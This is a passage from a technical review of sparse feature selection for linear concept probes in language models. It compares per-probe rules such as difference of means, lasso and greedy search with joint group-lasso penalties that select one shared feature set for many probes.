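# Shared sparse feature sets for many concept probes in language models

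## Concept probes, sparse features and three meanings of sharing

A concept probe is a small linear classifier that predicts one labelled concept, such as past tense or truthfulness, from the numbers inside a language model. Researchers first used these classifiers to learn what a model represents and at which layer. More recently, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, they have also used probes to monitor a running model for dangerous requests or deception. Monitoring for many things requires many probes, and developers usually train each one separately. It is an open question whether those probes could all read from one small set of units inside the model, or whether each concept needs its own. Statisticians were studying the same problem, in regressions that share variables, well before anyone probed language models.

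### Reading a concept from an activation vector

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token. This list is the activation vector, written h, and it has d entries. A linear probe gives every entry a weight, adds up the weighted entries and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

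The vector w holds the weights. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists a linear probe with 5,377 parameters for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. These are one weight for each of 5,376 entries, plus the constant.

Logistic regression is the standard way to find w and b. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes it out for a probe that reads h at the last token of a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is grammatical. With N labelled sentences, and y equal to 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one, training minimises

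−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe makes wrong predictions with high confidence. The last term keeps the weights small but almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so an ordinary probe uses all d entries. A sparse probe uses only a few. In k-sparse probing, for example, the researcher limits the probe to at most k entries.

A high score shows that the concept is linearly readable from h, but not that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even networks with random, untrained weights make broad families of properties linearly readable.

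### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A component is any unit that a probe can read. The simplest is a neuron, a single coordinate of h. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for over a hundred properties of text in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to one thing, such as Python code. In the early layers, many neurons fired on large collections of unrelated word sequences, and detecting a compound such as "social security" took a combination of several neurons.

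The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model can store more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the d entries of h, and a concept is present to the degree that h contains its pattern. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so any further direction must overlap with others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five concepts whose directions are spaced 72° apart in a plane. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31. An error of that size is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once. Shi and colleagues, following the definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), use the term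 "superposition" only when the directions overlap and a single decoding procedure can still recover every concept to a set accuracy.

A neuron that responds to several concepts is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. A sparse probe for either concept needs one neuron before the rotation and two after it, so the number of components it needs depends on the choice of coordinates. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues probe the inner units of the model's feed-forward blocks. A nonlinearity acts on each of these units separately, which makes a single unit more likely to be meaningful on its own.

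A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the model's own coordinates with a larger set of learned ones. In the notation of the probe above, with the primer of Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, as the guide, its two halves are

encoder: z = ReLU(Uh + a)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder turns h into M numbers, the latents, where M is usually much larger than d; ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the columns of D. Each column is the direction for one latent, and its weight is that latent's activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so that only a few latents are active on any one input. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values. Both methods are based on the idea that a corpus may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains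 very few.

Many latents have short descriptions, such as "Arabic text", but the dictionary is not the same as the model's list of concepts. The largest dictionaries have tens of millions of latents, and Shi and colleagues relay a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. Latents also don't generally make better probes. Peng and colleagues review a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers on SAE latents failed to outperform classifiers on h itself. However, latents give a person a better chance of being able to say what each component responds to.

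### Many probes in one matrix

Let T probes take the same list of components as input. Their weights form a matrix W, where W_jt is the weight of component j in probe t. The support of probe t is the set of components with non-zero weight in that probe, S_t = { j : W_jt ≠ 0 }. The union support, S = S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_T, is the set of components that at least one probe uses. Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, define the same objects for regressions and describe the search for S as row selection, since a component outside S has a row of zeros in W.

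The overlap of two supports of equal size k is the fraction of components they have in common, |S_1 ∩ S_2| / k. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) compares sets of neurons by dividing the number in common by the size of one of the two sets. When the sizes differ, the result depends on which set is used as the denominator. If a set of 10 lies inside a set of 40, the formula gives 100% with the smaller set and 25% with the larger.

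Six components and three probes, each using two components, are enough to show how these quantities come apart.

| Supports of the three probes | Non-zero weights in W | Size of union support | Overlap of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| {1,2}, {1,2}, {1,2} | 6 | 2 | 100% |

Every probe in the table is equally sparse, yet the union support has size six when the supports are disjoint and two when they coincide. Sparsity within each probe is therefore no evidence of a small shared set. Average overlap doesn't determine the size of the shared set either, because the two middle lines have identical pairwise overlaps but unions of different sizes. A joint penalty on whole rows of W is one way to favour the lower lines of the table over the upper ones.

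Much of the published evidence is not enough to distinguish these cases. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) evaluates dictionaries on the same 113 tasks, using the one or five most discriminative latents for each task. With five latents per task, there could be anywhere from 5 to 565 distinct latents across all tasks, and the accuracies would not show how many.

Overlap should also be compared with chance, because random sets share components too. If two sets of k components are drawn independently at random from d, each member of the first has a k/d chance of being in the second. The sets therefore share k²/d components on average, an overlap of k/d. In the toy case above, this is 2²/6, or two thirds of a component, an overlap of 33%.

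In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) selected the 50 most informative neurons for each grammatical category in each language. They report an average overlap of about 20% across three models, or ten neurons in fifty. In multilingual BERT, an early model with d = 768, two random sets of 50 neurons would share about 3.3 (50²/768), or 6.5%, so the reported overlap is roughly three times chance. In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, two random sets of 50 would share about 0.05 latents, and ten in common would be about 200 times chance, so raw overlaps from neurons and from latents are not comparable.

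If T probes each use k of d features chosen at random, the expected size of their union support is d(1 − (1 − k/d)^T). A hundred probes that each use 50 random neurons out of 768 would together use nearly all 768. If they instead drew from 49,152 latents, they would use about 4,760.

These formulas assume that every component is equally likely to be picked. Real selection methods may favour some components whatever the concept, such as those that vary most, and then the formulas underestimate the overlap expected by chance. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) adds a stricter comparison by running the same selection on a copy of the model with random weights. An average overlap also doesn't show whether a particular pair overlaps more than chance. For each pair of languages, Stańczak and colleagues computed the probability of an overlap at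 least as large as the one observed under random selection, and corrected for the number of pairs. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was significant for 40% of 666 language pairs for grammatical number, and for none of 105 pairs for mood.

### Three meanings of "shared"

The literature uses the word "shared" for at least three different findings, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

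Stańczak and colleagues asked whether one concept uses the same neurons in different languages. Such a comparison uses probes that predict the same concept but are trained on different data. The same question applies to domains, for example whether "harmful reply" uses the same components in medical conversations as in everyday dilemmas. Even if every concept used the same neurons across languages and domains, number, tense and truthfulness could each occupy neurons that no other concept uses, and the union support would then grow with every new concept.

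Whether different concepts use the same components is a separate question. For each of several English agreement constructions, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons* intervened on the model, without using a probe, to find the 30 neurons with the largest causal effect on its output. The constructions had many of these neurons in common with each other, but none or almost none in common with two comparison tasks, one on the plausibility of meanings and one on common word pairs. If agreement is treated as a single concept, this result belongs with the cross-language findings instead.

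Finally, many probes may draw different subsets from one small pool. Obozinski and colleagues address this case. They allow a variable to matter to all of the regressions, some, one or none, and propose finding the union of the supports first, then each regression's support within it. The subsets don't have to overlap much, even when the pool is small. Twenty components contain 15,504 different subsets of five, so thousands of probes could each have a different support, with some pairs sharing no components.

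Whether many probes can share one small set of features depends on the size of their union support, which is the set of features used by at least one probe. Probes that all use the same features are the extreme case of a small union. Agreement across languages doesn't show whether the union is small.

### What a shared set would be good for

The most practical reason for probes to share latents is that it reduces the labour of interpreting them. Someone has to work out what each latent responds to and check that description. SAEs have too many latents for people to do this by hand, so researchers commonly ask a language model to compare texts on which a latent is highly active with texts on which it is not, then test the resulting description on further texts. A hundred probes with five latents each need 500 descriptions if no two probes share a latent, but only twenty if they all use the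 same set of twenty latents. Researchers can then check each description far more thoroughly.

Cheaper monitoring is a weaker argument than it looks. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) puts the cost of a probe on the last token at about 2H operations, where H is the length of the activation vector, against 2PL for a separate monitor with P parameters that reads L tokens. For Gemma-3-27B the probe costs some 10,750 operations, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters spends 16 trillion on 1,000 tokens. A hundred dense probes still come to only about a million, which leaves little to save. (All this assumes that the monitored model itself produces the activations. If another model has to re-read the text first, most of the advantage is gone.)

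The size of the pool matters with SAE latents because each latent requires one row of the encoder, or about 10,750 operations again. Five hundred latents would take about 5.4 million operations, more than the hundred dense probes, and twenty would take about 215,000. This saving requires an encoder that can compute latents one at a time, but a TopK encoder has to compute them all before it can keep the largest.

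The most interesting reason is that labels are scarce. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts people most want to monitor, so developers usually have a language model write them. The effect of having less training data depends on the concept. Checkervarty measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Cutting the training set from 590 samples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes situations or harmful replies, and by up to 0.21 for probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

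If concepts draw on a common pool of components, the labels for all the concepts help identify that pool. A probe with few labels then only has to choose from the pool instead of from thousands of candidates. Obozinski and colleagues show for linear regression that, once the union of the supports (the sets of features with nonzero weights) is known and small, fitting ordinary least squares and dropping the small weights is enough to find each support.

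Pooling can only help if the probes have something in common, and Checkervarty's results suggest that this isn't guaranteed even within a single concept. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds when a language model had written the samples, and 0.87 on real ones. For instruction-following, the scores were 0.80 and 0.59, the latter not far above guessing. However, these were dense probes, so the lower scores show only that a complete set of weights failed to carry over. Two kinds of conversation could use the same components with different weights, and the probe would then transfer badly despite the shared support.

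## Selecting features for one probe at a time

Researchers usually choose the components of a sparse probe one concept at a time. Let x be the list of d values that a probe is allowed to read, whether neurons or SAE latents, and let x_C be the values of the components in a set C. With a limit of k components, the ideal set is

C* = argmax over sets with |C| ≤ k of Σ log p(y | x_C)

The sum runs over labelled examples, and p(y | x_C) is the probability that a probe trained on C assigns to the correct label y. Trying every set is rarely possible. For example, there are about 2.2 trillion ways to pick five neurons out of 768, and each would need its own probe. The rules in use are therefore approximations, and they differ mainly in whether they account for how components work together.

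### Ranking by difference of means

The quickest rule scores each component by how far its average value differs between positive and negative examples:

s_j = | mean of x_j over positives − mean of x_j over negatives |

The researcher keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains an ordinary probe on them. For a concept with more than two values, such as grammatical person, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) adds up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. Computing the scores requires only averaging and sorting, with no training.

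However, the score rates each component in isolation. If a component scores highly, a near-copy of it does too, although the copy adds almost nothing. Components that are useful only in combination can also score poorly. Suppose x₁ is the concept plus some noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The average of x₂ is the same for positive and negative examples, so its score is zero, yet x₁ − x₂ recovers the concept exactly.

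### The L1 penalty

The lasso trains one probe on all the components with a penalty that removes most of them. It minimises

L(w, b) + λ Σ |w_j|

where L is the logistic loss. The squared penalty of an ordinary probe, αw_j², pulls a weight towards zero at a rate of 2αw_j, which fades as the weight shrinks. The pull of the L1 penalty is λ however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ. Because training adjusts all the weights together, the lasso can find the pair x₁ and x₂ in the example above, though its choice among strongly correlated components can be close to arbitrary.

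λ controls the number of components only indirectly, and it also shrinks the weights that survive. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to select components, then fit a new probe on them. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* joins the activation vectors of all layers into one vector and adjusts λ until 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the weights are non-zero. It then trains a new probe, with a squared penalty, on the selected neurons. For comparison, it trains probes on random sets of neurons of the same size and averages the results over 30 draws.

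The selected sets still worked well at 0.01%, or about ten neurons, on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimally different sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Random sets also did better than chance, but they fell further behind the selected sets as the sets got smaller. Grammaticality can evidently be read from many places in these models, so there are probably several good sets of ten neurons, and it might be possible to choose one that other probes could also use.

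### k-sparse probing in 2023

Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection rules on Pythia models. They took yes-or-no features from ten labelled text datasets, covering properties such as part of speech, programming language and the occupations of people named in the text. They trained probes on one to eight neurons and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the probe flags). The averages below use the best layer for each feature and model.

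| Selection rule | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Size of L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Optimal sparse probing is an exact search that can prove no better set of k neurons exists for its classifier. With one neuron, the four real selection rules score almost the same. With eight, the L1 ranking scores 1.6 points higher than difference of means, as one would expect if scoring neurons in isolation selects some redundant ones.

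The comparison probably favors the simple rule slightly. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut the candidates to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, and to only 50 for the exact search, which often reached its one-minute limit before it finished. A neuron like x₂ above would have been removed before the slower methods ran.

For larger sets, they used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats. They reduced the number of neurons from 256 to one and found that larger models needed fewer neurons on average. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became readable from fewer neurons, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some concepts can need more neurons in a larger model. For example, it may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants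 in code and shouting, so a probe for text in capitals needs several neurons instead of one.

Not every concept was sparse. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false completions of factual statements, small sets of neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. At least in those models, a shared set of a few dozen neurons would have been of little use to a probe for truthfulness.

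A probe may also need several neurons because its concept is composite. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". Each of those neurons would be useful to other probes, so a probe can need several components without needing any that are unique to its concept.

### Greedy forward selection

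Greedy forward selection builds the set one component at a time. It starts from the empty set, and each step adds the component that most improves the predictions on held-out examples:

j* = argmax over j not in C of Σ log p(y | x_C, x_j), then C ← C ∪ {j*}

A near-copy of a chosen component now adds almost nothing, and x₂ becomes useful once x₁ is in the set. But the search never removes an earlier pick, so it can miss a set whose members are useful only together.

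The main obstacle is cost. Picking 50 neurons from 768 takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes for a single concept. (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, put it at 37,893, which is the total for 51 steps.)

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, got round this with a probe that needs training only once. By "intrinsic probing" they mean finding out which neurons carry a property, and not only whether a probe can read it. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they estimate the mean μ_v and the covariance Σ_v of the activation vectors with that value. Bayes' rule then gives

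p(v | x_C) ∝ p(v) · N(x_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C)

where N is the density of the multivariate normal distribution and the subscript C keeps only the entries for neurons in C. Removing a neuron from a normal distribution only means deleting its entry from the mean and its row and column from the covariance. One fit therefore yields a probe for every possible set, and each greedy step only has to evaluate the candidates. The boundary between two values can be curved, so this is not strictly a linear probe.

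Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this method to grammatical properties in 36 languages. In multilingual BERT, 35 of the 768 neurons captured, on average, a reasonable amount of the information, and further neurons added less and less. Two neurons largely separated the English past tense from the present. fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, almost always encoded a property in fewer dimensions than BERT. The probing method assumes that the informative neurons are normally distributed, and it struggles when they are not.

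### The latent-variable probe

Stańczak and colleagues kept the greedy search but dropped the normal distribution. They trained a single linear probe to cope with missing neurons, so that it could score any set without retraining. "Latent" has its statistical meaning of "unobserved" here and has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE. The unobserved variable is the set C itself:

p(y | h) = Σ_C p(C) · p_θ(y | h_C)

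The prior p(C) treats all sets as equally likely, and θ stands for the weights of the probe. For BERT the sum has 2^768 terms, far too many to compute. Stańczak and colleagues approximate it with a distribution q that includes each neuron independently, with a learned probability r_j:

r_j = e^(φ_j) / (1 + e^(φ_j))

q(C) = Π_(j in C) r_j · Π_(j not in C) (1 − r_j)

Training adjusts θ and φ to maximise, summed over the examples,

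E_q[ log p_θ(y, C | h) ] + H(q)

which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. In practice, each step draws five sets from q, sets the neurons outside each set to zero, and checks the predictions. The update to θ improves the predictions on those sets, and the update to φ makes the sets that worked well more likely to come up again. The entropy H(q) rewards variety, which discourages q from settling on a few sets too early. A second version draws the size of the set first and then a set of that size.

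Greedy selection still produces the final list of neurons, using the same θ for every candidate set. The probabilities r_j affect training but are not used as the ranking.

Both versions generally recovered more information about the property than the Gaussian probe or an ordinary linear probe with some inputs set to zero, across 29 language-property pairs in six languages. For grammatical number in English, the version with independent draws took minutes at most, while retraining for every set took hours. Some properties needed more neurons in one language than in another, and the most informative neurons for number and gender overlapped strongly across languages.

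### A good probe can come with a poor ranking

All these studies judge a selection by the accuracy of a probe that uses it. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They paired the Gaussian classifier and a linear one with each of seven rankings of the neurons: the Gaussian greedy order, the order by size of linear weights, the order by difference of means, the reverse of each, and a random order. They tested every pairing on 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

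In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, as expected. In the rest, one classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the other did with its own best neurons. Sometimes the better one was the Gaussian classifier, partly because it was better at memorising which words carry which label. In other cases it failed to fit the data and did worse than a linear probe with badly chosen neurons. For small sets, the linear probe did better with neurons from the Gaussian search than with those that had the largest weights in its own training.

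The selection rule affects how much the components of two probes overlap, as well as how accurate the probes are. Ranking neurons by difference of means gave top-100 sets for grammatical number in Spanish and in French that shared 70 neurons, where chance would give 13. The Gaussian search rarely produced consistent sets across languages. A low overlap between two probes can therefore come from the selection rule, and it is weak evidence about the model unless a second rule also finds a low overlap.

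### Selecting SAE latents

Work on SAEs has mostly returned to the simplest rule, which is to rank latents by comparing their mean activations on positive and negative examples. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run on over 200 SAEs, uses this rule and trains a linear probe on the top k latents, for k = 1, 2 or 5. It concentrates on k = 1, since a concept that maps to a single latent is the easiest for a person to interpret. The probe's accuracy tests whether the SAE's dictionary contains a latent that matches the concept well, even though the SAE was trained without labels for it.

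In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes are better than ordinary ones on the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier. The tasks include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token, computed the SAE latents, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute difference of means, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those.

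The competing methods, which read the activation vector directly, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each dataset on validation data, as a practitioner would, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test scores. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly.

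The researchers expected more from SAEs where data are poor, because a short list of meaningful latents should be harder to overfit. They tried four such regimes:

- scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- class imbalance, with between 5% and 95% positives
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- covariate shift, with test examples that differ from the training ones, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures

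Validation data would be misleading under noise and covariate shift, so the comparison in those regimes was directly between one SAE probe and logistic regression. SAE probes beat logistic regression on some individual datasets but gave no consistent gain in any regime, and they often did worse under covariate shift.

Poor performance under covariate shift was partly due to feature selection. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English and then in other languages. The top eight latents by difference of means included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the shifted test by 0.024. Latents selected by accident also inflate the number of components that a collection of probes appears to need.

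A fixed k is another crude choice, because some concepts need more components than others. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, a method for finding the SAE latents that match a named object, lets the data set the number. It was developed for SDXL, an image generator, so its results don't carry over to language models directly, but nothing in the rule is specific to images. ESSI ranks the latents by

score_j = (share of total activation that latent j has on the concept) − (share that it has on the other concepts)

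and then keeps the smallest number that nearly matches a probe on all latents:

k = min { k ≤ 64 : accuracy(top k) ≥ 0.95 · accuracy(all) }

If no k up to 64 passes, the procedure uses 64. A binary search finds k with about seven probes instead of 64, assuming accuracy doesn't fall as k grows. When the classes are imbalanced, a probe can pass the threshold without learning the concept. For example, if a probe on all latents is 96% accurate, the target is 91.2%, so a probe that always predicts "no" would pass if 92% of the examples are negative.

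### What separate selection leaves undone

None of these rules gives a component any credit for being useful to a second probe. Each one fills in the weight matrix W a column at a time. If someone trains T lasso probes, the total they minimise is

Σ_t [ L_t(w_t) + λ Σ_j |W_jt| ]

and a given weight on component j costs probe t the same whether no other probe uses that component or all of them do. Suppose that component 17 gives one probe an accuracy of 91.2% and component 18 gives it 91.1%, while for another probe the figures are the other way round. Separate selection picks both components. Either one would have served both probes at a cost of a tenth of a percentage point.

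If a hundred probes use ten components each, their union can contain anywhere from 10 to 1,000 components, and none of these rules favours a smaller union.

Some common choices even push towards the upper end by discouraging probes from sharing features. ESSI subtracts a latent's activity on other concepts, so a latent that is equally active on all twenty of Baker's objects scores zero (one shared by only two objects loses little). SAEBench includes a separate test that turns off the latents most relevant to one class and gives a higher score when the probes for other classes are unaffected. Under this test, the ideal is for each class to have separate latents. When Gurnee and colleagues report the best layer for each feature, features with different best layers cannot share a neuron.

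These papers rarely report the size of the union. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how many distinct neurons their probes used. Antverg and Belinkov report overlaps between pairs of sets, which imply that the Spanish and French sets for number together contain 130 neurons, but those sets cover only one concept in two languages.

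## Selecting one feature set for all probes with a joint penalty

To get a small union, sharing a component has to cost less than using separate ones. The standard method is to train all T probes together and minimise

Σ_t L_t(w_t, b_t) + λ Σ_j ‖W_j‖

‖W_j‖ = √(W_j1² + … + W_jT²)

L_t is the logistic loss of probe t. Row j of W holds every probe's weight on component j, and ‖W_j‖ is the Euclidean length of that row. Statisticians call the second term the L2,1 norm or the group-lasso penalty. With a single probe, the length of a row is the absolute value of its only entry, so the objective is the ordinary lasso.

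Suppose each of a hundred probes has a weight of 1 on a single component. If the probes use a hundred different components, the joint penalty is 100λ. If they all use the same one, it is √100 · λ = 10λ. Separate L1 penalties would total 100λ in both cases.

### Why whole rows go to zero

Take a component that no probe uses yet, and let g_jt be the gradient of probe t's loss with respect to its weight on component j. Moving the row away from zero by a small distance ε adds λε to the penalty, whatever the direction. The move lowers the total loss by at most about ε‖g_j‖, where g_j collects the gradients from all T probes. The row therefore stays at zero as long as

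‖g_j‖ ≤ λ

Separate L1 penalties apply the test |g_jt| ≤ λ to each probe individually. The joint penalty can select a component because it is slightly useful to many probes, even if no single probe would have selected it.

Once a row is in use, further weights in it add less to the penalty. If one probe has a weight of 0.5 on a component, giving a second probe a weight of 0.1 lengthens the row from 0.5 to about 0.51. This increases the penalty by about 0.01λ, compared with 0.1λ if the row were unused, and for very small weights the increase is close to zero. As *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) points out, the penalty encourages sparsity between groups but not within them. In general, every probe therefore ends up with a non-zero weight on every selected component. The method finds a union support, and identifying which of its components each probe needs takes a further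 step.

The length of a row does not depend on the signs of its weights, so a component can count towards one concept and against another and still be worth keeping for both.

### From grouped variables to grouped tasks

The penalty was developed to solve a problem within a single regression. A factor such as blood group enters a regression as several yes-or-no variables, and a researcher usually wants to keep or drop the whole factor. In *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, Yuan and Lin (2006) observed that the lasso selects these variables individually, so it often keeps more factors than necessary, and its selection depends on how the researcher coded the factors. They instead penalised the length of each factor's vector of coefficients. They called this method the group lasso and credited the formula to Bakin (1999).

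Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan (2010), in *Joint covariate selection and joint subspace selection for multiple classification problems*, kept the formula but redefined a group as the weights that one variable has in several classification problems, which form a row of W. They note that Argyriou and colleagues had independently proposed the same penalty for several responses.

Their main test on real data used handwriting. For each of nine easily confused pairs of letters, such as g and s, they trained one classifier for each of 40 writers. With raw pixels as inputs, the average error over the nine pairs was 5.2% for the joint penalty and 10.2% for independent lassos. With pen strokes as inputs, which are individually more informative, the average was 4.0% for the joint penalty and 4.4% for the lassos, and the joint penalty did worse on three pairs. But it typically kept fewer than 50 of the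 thousand or so strokes, while the lassos kept three to five times as many.

All 40 classifiers in each of these runs separate the same two letters, so the experiment tests one concept across different domains. Two smaller experiments are closer to a bank of different probes. Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan first classified handwritten digits, training on only a tenth of the data, and the joint penalty lowered the error from 4.1% to 2.9%. They then classified four types of cancer by gene activity. Here the joint penalty was no more accurate than separate penalties, but it needed 57 genes instead of 85. In both experiments the classes exclude each other, so a feature that counts towards one class counts against the rest. Probes for unrelated concepts, such as tense and truthfulness, don't have this reason to share features.

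### The algorithm

The length of a row has a kink at zero, so plain gradient descent rarely lands exactly there. Proximal gradient descent handles the loss and the penalty in separate steps. Starting from W = 0, it repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient G of the summed logistic losses. For component j and probe t, this is Σ (p − y) x_j over the examples of probe t.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step, V = W − ηG, where η is the step size. Update the constants b_t in the same way.
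3. Multiply each row of V by max(0, 1 − τ/‖V_j‖), where τ = ηλ. The result is the new W.

The multiplier in the last step is the exact solution of a small problem, which is to find the row u that minimises

½‖u − V_j‖² + τ‖u‖

The best u points in the same direction as V_j, since a vector of the same length in any other direction would be further from V_j. Its length γ minimizes ½(γ − ‖V_j‖)² + τγ, so γ = max(0, ‖V_j‖ − τ). *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls this operation block soft-thresholding. The lasso uses the same algorithm, except that the third step moves each entry towards zero by τ separately. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) notes that, in general, switching from L1 to a structured penalty only requires replacing this step.

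Both parts of the objective are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. *Multi-Task Feature Learning Via Efficient l2,1-Norm Minimization* (Liu, Ji and Ye, 2009) gives faster solvers. It rewrites the problem in two equivalent smooth forms and solves them with Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent.

The table shows one shrinkage step for three probes. Each row of numbers holds the weights on one component after the gradient step.

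| Row after the gradient step | Length | Joint penalty, τ = 0.6 | Separate L1, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.693 | (0.054, 0.054, 0.054) | dropped |
| (0.55, 0, 0) | 0.55 | dropped | (0.05, 0, 0) |
| (0.55, 0.3, 0) | 0.626 | (0.023, 0.013, 0) | (0.05, 0, 0) |

The multiplier for the first component is 1 − 0.6/0.693 ≈ 0.134, which shrinks each 0.4 to 0.054. The joint penalty keeps this component because the weak evidence from three probes adds up, and it drops the second, which has stronger evidence from only one probe. Separate L1 penalties drop the first component and keep the second. The third component is as useful to the first probe as the second component is, but the joint penalty keeps it because it is also somewhat useful to another probe.

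The two thresholds in the table are different. At equal thresholds, the joint penalty would keep every component that separate L1 keeps, because a row is always at least as long as its largest entry. It loses private features only because it needs a higher threshold to exclude noise. An irrelevant component has small gradients by chance. If these are about 0.05 in each of a hundred probes, the component's row has a length of about 0.5, and λ must be higher than that to exclude it. If only one probe needs a component, that probe's gradient must then exceed the same threshold by itself, which is about ten times the chance level.

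Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the probes' features overlap and how many labels the probes have. *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression* (2011) offers a compromise that splits W into a part with few non-zero rows and a part with scattered weights specific to individual probes.

### Other ways to choose one set

**The L1/L∞ penalty.** This replaces the length of each row with its largest absolute entry:

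λ Σ_j max_t |W_jt|

Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan cite Turlach, Venables and Wright (2005) for this version, which encourages sharing more strongly. If a hundred probes each have a weight of 1 on the same component, the total penalty is λ instead of 10λ. Once one probe has a large weight on a component, the others can have weights up to the same size without increasing the penalty.

However, it distorts the weights. Its shrinkage step caps the largest entries of a row at a common level, and sets the whole row to zero if the absolute values of its entries sum to τ or less, as *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) shows. At τ = 0.6, the row (0.55, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.125, 0.125, 0), so the difference between the first two probes disappears. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* notes that this preference for equal magnitudes may be undesirable. It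 probably is for concept probes, since there is no reason for a component to matter equally to every concept that uses it.

**Simultaneous greedy selection.** Greedy forward selection can also be used for many probes, by adding at each step the component that most improves the predictions of all the probes taken together. Kolar and Xing (2010), in *Ultra-high Dimensional Multiple Output Learning With Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, studied this for linear regression. They were interested in problems such as finding the genetic variants that affect many traits, and judged joint penalties impractical for such problems beyond about 10,000 variables and 1,000 outputs.

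Their procedure starts from an empty set C. It tries each remaining variable in turn, fits every output by least squares on C plus that variable, and adds up the squared errors over all outputs to get RSS, the total squared error. The variable with the smallest total joins C. Among the sets that this produces, they choose the one that minimises

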